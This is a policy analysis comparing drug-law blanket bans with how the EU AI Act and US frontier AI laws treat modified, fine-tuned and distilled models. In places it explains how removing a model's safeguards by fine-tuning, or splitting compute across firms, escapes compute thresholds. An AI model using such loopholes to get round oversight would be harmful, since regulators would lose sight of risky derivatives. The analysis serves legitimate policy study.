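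Almost all of the fall was among people who also used other illegal drugs, so respect for the law was probably not the main reason. Higher prices and less convenience are more likely explanations. A Scottish drugs charity reported that over three years the price of synthetic cannabinoids rose from £7 to £12 a gram, and the price of stimulants from £10 to £30. It is unclear whether former users moved to other drugs, because cannabis and cocaine already had so many more users that the survey could not have detected any who switched.

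### Where the trade went

Most British websites complied as readily as the shops did. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British-run sites on the open web that it thought were selling new psychoactive substances. When the ban began, 68 closed or stopped selling these drugs and 17 announced that they had moved to the EU. The other 19 stayed active, but only three of them remained by August 2017. Foreign sites were harder to influence. Researchers who searched for one synthetic cannabinoid found 47 websites willing to sell it to British buyers in March 2016 and still found 38 in June.

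Sales by British vendors on the dark web, which buyers reach with software that hides their identity, dipped when the ban came in, then grew faster than sales across the EU as a whole. Researchers who counted dark-web listings for synthetic cannabinoids in 2016 and 2017 found that only China had more than Britain.

Street dealers began selling spice almost immediately, often near the shops that had stocked it. They sold it in plain bags, without the branding that had at least let buyers identify the product. Test purchases in Manchester contained synthetic cannabinoids up to 700 times stronger than those the head shops had sold, though such drugs were becoming more potent in other countries too.

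The effects on vulnerable users varied by place. In a small survey of homeless people in Exeter who were current or recent users, 61 per cent said in July 2016 that they took these drugs regularly. By February 2017 the figure had fallen to 25 per cent, and the organisers attributed much of the change to higher prices and lower availability. Drug workers in Sheffield saw no difference and reported that many buyers and sellers thought spice was still legal.

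The ban worked least well in prisons, even though they are the one place where the Act makes simple possession a crime. This fits well with an explanation Reuter and Pardo offered before the ban took effect. They wrote that people buy new drugs because they want a legal substitute, a drug that routine tests will miss, or a new experience. A blanket ban removes only the first reason. Prisoners had taken synthetic cannabinoids largely because drug tests did not detect them. Prisons in England and Wales added these drugs to random testing in September 2016, but use remained high.

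### New substances kept appearing

The Home Office judged that ministers had missed their aim of ending the "cat and mouse" game with chemists. Under the ban, British sellers could no longer make a product legal by changing the molecule, but chemists were also designing drugs for countries that still banned drugs by chemical structure. A new compound also kept one advantage in Britain, because the blanket ban carried lighter penalties than the 1971 Act.

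The range of drugs on the market may have narrowed after the ban. A Welsh service that tests drugs sent in by the public and local organisations identified 128 new psychoactive substances in the year before the ban and 73 in the year after. The number of synthetic cannabinoids among them fell from 46 to 12. Sellers may have had less reason to offer such a wide range once they no longer had to keep ahead of a list of banned drugs.

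The two drug laws also work poorly together. In December 2016 the ACMD asked for a temporary order against etizolam, a sedative that was killing people in Scotland. The minister refused, because the order would have removed etizolam from the blanket ban and made it legal to possess in prison. Etizolam came under the 1971 Act the following June. The blanket ban had made supplying it illegal in May 2016, but deaths involving it in Scotland still rose from 100 to 259 in the year after that ban.

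The recent opioid outbreaks support the same conclusion. The blanket ban covers psychoactive compounds that Britain's generic definitions do not, so supplying orphines was already illegal when they arrived. Police could bring charges from the first day, but the ban did not keep the drugs out, and ministers still resorted to a temporary order.

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. That is fair for open sales and recreational use by adults, but it overstates the Act's success in reducing harm, given what happened in Scotland and in prisons.

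Before the Act took effect, 40 prominent scientific and policy figures called it "unenforceable in practice", which turned out to be wrong. Reuter and Pardo were more careful. They saw advantages in a total ban, since the government would no longer always be one step behind and dangerous new drugs would be less likely to reach the shops. But they thought better drafting could not solve the problems of defining psychoactivity, proving it and matching penalties to harm, because these were inherent in the idea. The courts have since accepted laboratory evidence more readily than Reuter and Pardo expected, though the objection about penalties still stands.

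### New Zealand's approval system

New Zealand also stopped waiting for each new drug to appear before banning it, but it gave manufacturers a legal way to sell. In the early 2000s a stimulant called BZP became popular there. The government restricted its sale to adults in 2005, then banned it in 2008 after health officials established that it was harmful. The Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 shifted the burden of proof from the state to the company, which could sell a new drug only after showing that it posed a low risk.

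Some existing products stayed on sale under interim approvals until Parliament cancelled those approvals in May 2014. Reuter and Pardo found no product legally on sale in April 2016, and they give several reasons why none had received full approval.

The government never defined "low risk", but it listed six factors to consider: toxicity, risk to public health, potential to cause death, potential to create dependence, likelihood of misuse, and appeal to vulnerable people. At least three of these go well beyond what ordinary drug testing measures. Restrictions on animal testing ruled out a standard source of safety evidence, and other tests cost too much for a market of 4.2 million people. The officials responsible had not produced workable regulations more than two years after the Act passed.

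Another problem was that none of New Zealand's six factors counts in a product's favour. A recreational drug was therefore judged on its risks alone, whereas regulators approve medicines with serious side effects when the benefits to patients outweigh them. Requiring approval before AI models are released could become a ban in the same way, if regulators demanded proof of low risk without saying which tests would provide it.

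### Blanket bans and prior approval on the four tests

British courts have applied the blanket ban more easily than its critics predicted, and the Home Office knew of no successful challenge to the definition by August 2018. The ban also gives sellers fairer warning than the American Analogue Act, since a shopkeeper usually knows what a product does to customers, even without knowing what is in it. Proving an offence still takes work. Of the offences that police in England and Wales had finished dealing with by the end of 2017, 40 per cent led to a charge or summons. Another 42 per cent went no further because of problems with the evidence or because a case was not in the public interest. A court in New Zealand has much less to establish, since it only needs to know whether the product has approval.

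The Irish and British laws both catch new variants better than any structural definition does. A chemist cannot escape either law by slightly changing a molecule, and neither law needs an amendment when a new family of drugs appears. In practice, though, it is hard to prosecute cases under the British law when nobody has tested the compound.

The British definition covers far too much on paper, but the exemptions and the focus on human consumption have protected most harmless uses. The Home Office found no evidence of damage to exempt trades or research. The British law is too broad in that it treats a mild drug and a lethal one alike. New Zealand's law is also too broad, because it would keep a low-risk drug off the market if its maker could not afford to prove the risk was low.

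Blanket bans ended most open retail sales in Ireland and Britain, and roughly halved the number of adults using these drugs in Britain. No list or generic definition had done that. But the people who stopped were mainly recreational users who could easily do without the drugs, while prisoners and many street users kept buying from dealers who had never depended on the drugs being legal. New Zealand had intended to replace an unregulated trade with a safer legal one, but by 2016 it had no legal trade.

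## The EU AI Act: when a modified model counts as a new one

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and do many other things. Someone who modifies a model that another company released can also become a provider, but the Act contains no test for when that happens. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, supplied one in July 2025. Its test depends mainly on how much computation went into the change, unlike the drug laws, which depend on what a substance is or does.

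The test appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they bind nobody outside the Commission, because only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who is a provider

The Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission assumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer does) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test can wrongly include or exclude a model. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

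The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether they charge for it or not. When a company uploads its model to a site like Hugging Face, the provider is the company rather than the site. But the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and shares it may have no duties, even if the change is large.

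Providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and document the model for regulators and companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate others. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure it against cyberattack.

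### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, a modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

The Commission sets a fixed threshold for modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

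The rule applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Under the April 2025 draft, a developer could also create a new model by modifying its own. The final version treats everything the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. A developer can therefore double the compute used to train its model without legally creating a new one, though its duties continue throughout the model's life. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, either of them might count as the modifier, which may depend on who controls the weights.

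### What it takes to cross the line

For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission accepts a rule of thumb. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

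A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table compares three changes with that line.

| Change to the model | Compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | On the line |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 times below |
| Averaging it with another model of the same size | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10 trillion times below |

Ten million tokens is roughly the text of a hundred novels, which is plenty for many fine-tuning jobs. The last figure is based on two multiplications and one addition for each pair of weights.

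The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Anyone who retrains the whole model crosses the threshold by using a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission intended this, so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, but the threshold still rises with the number of tokens used to train the original. The Commission's list of examples includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. A modifier would need 1.1 trillion tokens to cross the threshold for the first model and 12 trillion for the second, even though the second is about a sixth of the size.

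The fixed figures are much stricter. If nobody outside the company could estimate the compute behind the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 63 times lower. The fine-tuning job in the table would still be about 8,000 times too small to count. Each fixed figure is a third of the minimum compute for its category, so it will nearly always be below a third of the model's actual compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, identifies unknown compute as a difficulty in applying the rule.

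Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is probably the most likely way to cross the threshold because it can use a great deal of compute. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite an estimate that everything after the main training run may have taken 40 per cent of the compute for OpenAI's o1, or two-thirds as much as the main run. An outside company that used the same proportion of compute to modify an open-weight model would be well over the threshold.

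### Whether small changes add up

The one-third rule compares a single modification with the original model, and the guidelines have no provision for adding up successive modifications by different people. Suppose three companies train the 70-billion-parameter model one after another, each using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each company uses less than a third of the compute used to train either the base model or the version it started from. Together they raise the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, but none of them becomes a provider under the compute test.

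The April 2025 draft covered this case. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if the combined compute of the original model and the modification passed 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. They supported this provision because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the heaviest duties by dividing the work among themselves. The Commission left it out of the final rules for modifiers. The Commission could still find the third company's change significant for another reason, but a company planning ahead could not count on that.

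When deciding whether a merged model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights in the merge. If someone averaged two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the total would be 1.26 × 10²⁵, and the result would count as a model with systemic risk even though a laptop could do the averaging. It is unclear whether that person would be the merged model's provider, because the one-third rule concerns the compute used for the modification. In practice, people mostly merge models that share a base, and the shared training presumably counts only once.

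The three companies in the example would each need about 3.6 trillion tokens, so few companies could attempt it. Adding up the compute would make no difference for ordinary fine-tuning, because reaching the threshold would take 500,000 jobs of 10 million tokens each, and no known chain of fine-tunes on Hugging Face is nearly that long. A model's behaviour could change completely after far fewer jobs.

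CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, suggests a remedy in another part of the Act, the rules for systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. Regulators could require periodic checks on whether small updates, none substantial alone, have become substantial in total. The report warns that this would add to the compliance burden. It would work best where one company makes all the updates, since nobody is in a position to do the check when the updates come from a chain of strangers on Hugging Face.

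### What a new provider has to do

A developer that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to count as a new provider takes on fairly light duties, because the European Commission limits them to the modification. The new provider documents only what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. A provider based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it.

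Someone who publishes a modified model may have even fewer duties, because the Act partly exempts open-source models. Their providers don't have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative, because a published model is considered already transparent. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since published weights reveal little about that data.

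Many open-weight models will not qualify for this exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with more than a set number of users to get a further licence. A qualifying licence may require people to credit the developer or to release their own versions on similar terms, and it may place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A model also does not qualify if the developer charges for access or offers it only on a site with paid advertisements, though the developer may sell optional support.

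The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If someone modifies one of these models enough to cross the one-third line, the Commission presumes that the new version also has systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full set of safety duties, which the guidelines do not limit to the modification. Where the line is therefore matters much more for these models than for others.

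A company that keeps a modified model in-house may still have duties under the Act. CERRE explains that the Act's preamble relieves companies that use their own model only internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights, and does not involve a model with systemic risk. A company could lose this protection once a service it offers to customers depends on the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

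### The Commission's case for a light rule

The European Commission argues that the conditions for being a provider should be easy to check, because many people must work out whether they are one. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* made the same case for the 10²³ threshold, calling it fairly straightforward. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It expects few modifications to meet the one-third test now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

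This argument is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning. A duty to document every fine-tuned model on Hugging Face would have produced an enormous amount of paperwork about models that hardly anyone uses. A change that uses a third of the original compute also probably involves a great deal of new data, which the copyright duties are meant to cover.

The argument about safety is weaker. The Commission says modifiers above the threshold should take on the safety duties because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. That seems to imply that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Researchers advising the Commission doubt that anyone can do this reliably yet. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the example, normally has no provider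 with safety duties, so nobody has to consider what fine-tuning might do to it.

### Measuring behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing a model's behaviour before and after a modification to decide whether it counts as new. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* is their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In their view, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so regulators have to decide what kind of change matters.

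Their preferred measure is a capability profile. Testers use questions graded by difficulty to estimate the levels of the original and modified models in each of four cognitive domains. They then add up the sizes of the four differences, whether increases or decreases.

This method can detect small changes that accumulate. Suppose one person raises a model's level in one domain by 0.6, and someone else then raises another domain by 0.6. Each change measures 0.6, but the final model is 1.2 from the original. It would exceed a limit of 1 if testers compared it with the original base model rather than its immediate parent. A measure based on the largest single difference would still put the final model only 0.6 from the original. The distances add up exactly only if the changes affect different capabilities or push the same ones in the same direction.

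The study's other measure compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. If both models are right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for the correct answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for the wrong ones, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, CAPA is about 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always give the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models.

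The two measures can give opposite results. A modified model might get the same share of questions right while answering different ones correctly, which would change its CAPA score but not its profile. Or it might do far better on the hardest questions and answer the rest as before, which would change its profile a good deal but its CAPA score only slightly. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because breadth makes a model general-purpose.

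That preference is a problem for safety because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals mainly changes which requests it will answer, and could leave its profile almost the same. The paper suggests adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leaves this for later research. A CAPA comparison on questions about dangerous subjects might reveal some changes of this kind, since the choice of questions strongly affects the result.

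Testing every modified model would be a burden, so the study also considers proxies, including the cost of the modification, its compute, and the amount and variety of data. To validate a proxy, researchers would apply a single method at different strengths, for example compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, and measure how far each profile moved. If the proxy predicted the movement well enough, they could translate a limit on behaviour into a limit on the proxy. Compute would not work as a proxy for compression, which uses hardly any. For fine-tuning, it might not work equally well for adding and removing skills, because removing them is much easier.

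The one-third rule is a proxy of this sort, but it isn't based on experiments. The Commission uses it because it expects a change of that size to be significant.

The study does not set a threshold. The authors consider this a policy choice, and say it may also require data they did not have on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves regulators with a way to measure change and no rule they could apply now.

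### Adding a check for consequences

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the April draft, would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a second way to become a provider. Every modifier would scan for consequences by thinking through who the change might harm and how. Any who found a major new risk would be a provider, regardless of how much compute they used.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on posts from a hate-filled forum. This takes little compute, so under the one-third rule alone the person has no safety duties, and the original developer may not know that the new version exists. Hacker and Holweg would make this person a provider, and usually also anyone who removes a model's safeguards by altering its weights. Connecting a model to a company's document archive would not normally make someone a provider, but connecting it to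 a nuclear regulator's files might.

Hacker and Holweg also want an intermediate level of duties, between full duties and none. People who make substantial changes would carry out a proportionate risk assessment before release, and other modifiers would keep a short written analysis. Either group could still face lawsuits. EU countries have until December 2026 to bring in a revised product liability law, under which someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should apply this rule to any modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act.

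The proposal deals with the main weakness of the compute test, but people could argue over "major risk" much as they do over "substantially similar" in the American Analogue Act. A small company could do an honest scan, find nothing serious, and learn years later that the Commission disagreed. People who remove safeguards on purpose are unlikely to do the scan, although the Commission could later treat them as providers. Companies that already have compliance staff would find the scan easiest, but they are probably not the modifiers to worry about most.

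### Updating the thresholds

The Commission has already changed one threshold, raising the minimum for a general-purpose model from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP between the draft and final guidelines, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It said the smaller models it had used as examples were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it did not want to cover. At about that time, the research group Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, The Stack reported.

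The European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks through secondary legislation. To change the one-third rule, it only has to revise its guidelines, which it has promised to review when experience or technology requires. In June 2026, CERRE still cited the July 2025 guidelines for the rule on modifiers. The two fixed figures for modifiers are each a third of a threshold, so raising a threshold would also raise the corresponding figure.

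Hacker and Holweg point out that distillation and reinforcement learning can produce capable models with less compute, which favours lower compute thresholds or a different measure. But there is also an argument for raising the thresholds, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that standard to rise as AI improves.

Hacker and Holweg object to a rising standard because GPT-4 could drop out of the category when OpenAI released a better model, even though GPT-4 had not become any safer. They would tie the standard to the most advanced models of August 2024, or to a level that changes slowly. Their objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because people can keep downloading and modifying an old model long after its developer has replaced it.

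### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

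The AI Office has preferred to start by talking with companies. In official answers to common questions, described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission said it had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their safety duties.

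The Commission has also drafted rules on fines, described in Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. It would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. All this mostly concerns the original developers. Four months is too short for the one-third rule to have been tested much, particularly when the Commission expected it to cover so few people.

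### The one-third rule on the four tests

A court could apply the compute test more easily than most of the drug laws, since it only has to compare two numbers. Getting those numbers is harder, because nobody can tell from a model's weights exactly how much compute produced them. The court would have to rely on the modifier's records and on what the original developer had disclosed. The Commission also accepts estimates that are up to 30 per cent out, so cases near the threshold could be disputed. A modifier who stays below the threshold still cannot be certain that the model will not count as new, because the legal standard is a significant change and the threshold is only an indication of one.

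The rule is bad at catching new variants. Fine-tuning that removes safeguards uses far less compute than the threshold, as do merging and compression. The threshold mostly doesn't apply to distillation, because the student is a newly trained model and its developer need not count the compute that trained the teacher. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of another model's output takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, too little for the Commission to presume that the student is a general-purpose model, however much it learned. The Act's ban on systems that produce abusive sexual images is separate from this rule.

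The rule exempts harmless models better than any of the drug laws exempt harmless substances. Almost everyone who adapts a model to a language, a trade or a smaller computer can ignore it. But it does this by exempting nearly all modifications, including those regulators have most reason to care about.

There is no evidence yet that the rule has changed supply. It may eventually lead companies that make very large modifications to stop just short of a third, or to split the work among themselves. An order to recall an open-weight model would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

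## American frontier AI laws: derivatives written in and taken out

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most capable AI models, and two members of Congress have published a draft federal law. All four apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Two earlier texts also covered some models that other people make from a frontier model. California's governor vetoed one in 2024, and New York replaced the other in 2026. The later texts count only a developer's own changes.

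### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The final text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

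It also applied to a "covered model derivative", which meant an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy altered in some way other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned up to a limit, or a copy combined with other software. It is odd to call an exact copy a derivative, but the definition made the developer's duties follow the weights wherever they went.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of compute, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on all the duties of its developer. Below that compute limit, the original developer remained responsible. It had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and its safety plan had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would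 cause such harm. Under the EU's one-third rule, by contrast, a small modification creates no new duties for anyone.

### The $10 million problem

The clause on fine-tuned copies was flawed. It covered a copy fine-tuned with compute "not exceeding" 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so, read literally, it excluded copies that cost less than that to fine-tune.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, or about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. The table applies that price to four versions of a covered model.

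| Version | Approximate cost | Status on the bill's words | Who would have answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned with 10²⁰ operations | $100 | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model | Unclear |
| Fine-tuned with 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned with 4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | New covered model | Whoever fine-tuned it |

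Most readers interpreted the clause as its drafters presumably intended. Zvi's blog post *Guide to SB 1047* says that a fine-tuned model remained a derivative until it reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the dollar test but also treat everything below the compute limit as a derivative. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave the opposite interpretation, that a fine-tuned model needed *at least* 3 × 10²⁵ operations to be a derivative.

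The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, which had the compute limit for new covered models but not the dollar test. The drafters probably added the $10 million test later and put the same words into the definitions of a new covered model and a derivative. This spared cheap fine-tuning from the heaviest duties, but it also excluded almost all fine-tuned models from the definition of a derivative.

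A court might have read the clause more sensibly, because the original developer also had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. But a company sued over a $100 fine-tune would have had a good argument from the text, much as the maker of the Rio did. The problem would also have grown as computing became cheaper. Once the price fell by two-thirds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost $10 million, and no fine-tuning could cost enough and use little enough computing for the resulting model to count as a derivative. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount, apart from adjustments for inflation.

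### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers objected that someone who publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them. Others argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly in response, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

The final text partly addressed the open-source objection. It required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. The test in an early draft, summarised by LegiPlex, was whether developers could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. The final standard of reasonable care was easier to meet. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

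These were real concessions, but developers still had a duty to guard against harmful derivatives, even ones they did not control. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards and anyone could remove them, the developer's only safe course was to keep the weights private. A supporter of the bill could reasonably reply that it was meant to have this effect.

Another change mattered more for distilled models. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have covered a cheap distilled model that performed that well, whatever model it came from. The final version dropped this test and added the $100 million cost floor. *Legal Considerations* points out that the May version guarded against covering too little as technology improved, while the final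 version guarded against covering too much.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, as quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, he asked whether regulation should depend on the "cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He was objecting to compute thresholds in general, but the law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold and left out derivatives.

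### What SB 53 counts

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

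*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) does not mention derivatives, but its compute total includes both the original training run and any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. Under SB 1047, as Pistillo and Villalobos read it, the later training would not have counted, because the starting model was not already covered.

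If a company unconnected to the original developer downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²⁴, the result is arguably still a frontier model, since the original run counts. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and this company has used only a twentieth of the threshold. It apparently has no duties under the Act until it has used 10²⁶ operations of its own, enough to train a frontier model from scratch.

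The original developer has some duties that bear on other people's changes. SB 53 defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify, so publishing weights counts. A large developer must assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from its models, and it is certainly foreseeable that someone will remove the safeguards from published weights. But SB 53 does not explicitly require the assessment to cover this, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

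A developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers explain in their plans how they decide which modifications are substantial, so each in effect writes the rule for its own derivatives.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from one at a cost of more than $5 million.

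The Act defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This was the only one of these texts to name distillation, and the definition avoided the need to find any shared weights. But it had several gaps:

- A court would have had to decide whether two models' capabilities were similar, which could lead to the same disputes as "substantially similar" in the Analogue Act.
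- A student as large as its teacher did not count. Nor did a weaker student, even if it matched the teacher at one dangerous task.
- The clause covered only models distilled directly from a model above the compute line. Someone could distil the student again, and the grandchild would be outside the law.
- At a dollar for every 10¹⁸ operations, the $5 million floor equals 5 × 10²⁴. The student with 7 billion parameters in the section on the EU would cost about $42,000 to train.

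The Act's duties also applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled a $6 million student from a competitor's model would have made a frontier model, but it would have needed 17 such models to become a large developer. In practice, the distillation clause mostly extended the Act to smaller models made by companies it already covered.

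An earlier draft of the RAISE Act had no $5 million floor on distilled models. A reader commenting on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act* worried that an intern at a hedge fund might bring the whole firm under the law by distilling a model for a couple of hundred dollars. The requirement to have spent $100 million on frontier models would probably have prevented that, and the floor added later clearly rules it out.

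The technology industry still opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called it "an eviction notice" for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Zvi replied that none of them would have to do anything, and the bill's spending thresholds support his claim.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's law. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) has no distillation clause or cost floor. It also drops the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical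 harm, and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York seems to have dropped the distillation clause because it adopted California's definitions as a package. Hochul's complaint about specificity could apply to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but it was about the whole bill.

### Illinois and the federal draft

Illinois copied the same definitions. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. The Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words as California's law to count a developer's modifications, but it omits the phrase "the person has used" from the definition of a frontier developer. A lawyer could therefore argue that someone who slightly fine-tunes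 another company's frontier model is also a frontier developer. That argument is a stretch, and its result would be strange for a law aimed at the largest companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and asked for comments before introducing a bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even one that has trained a frontier model. The Secretary of Commerce could make rules on which modifications are "substantial" or "material", so developers would no longer decide that themselves.

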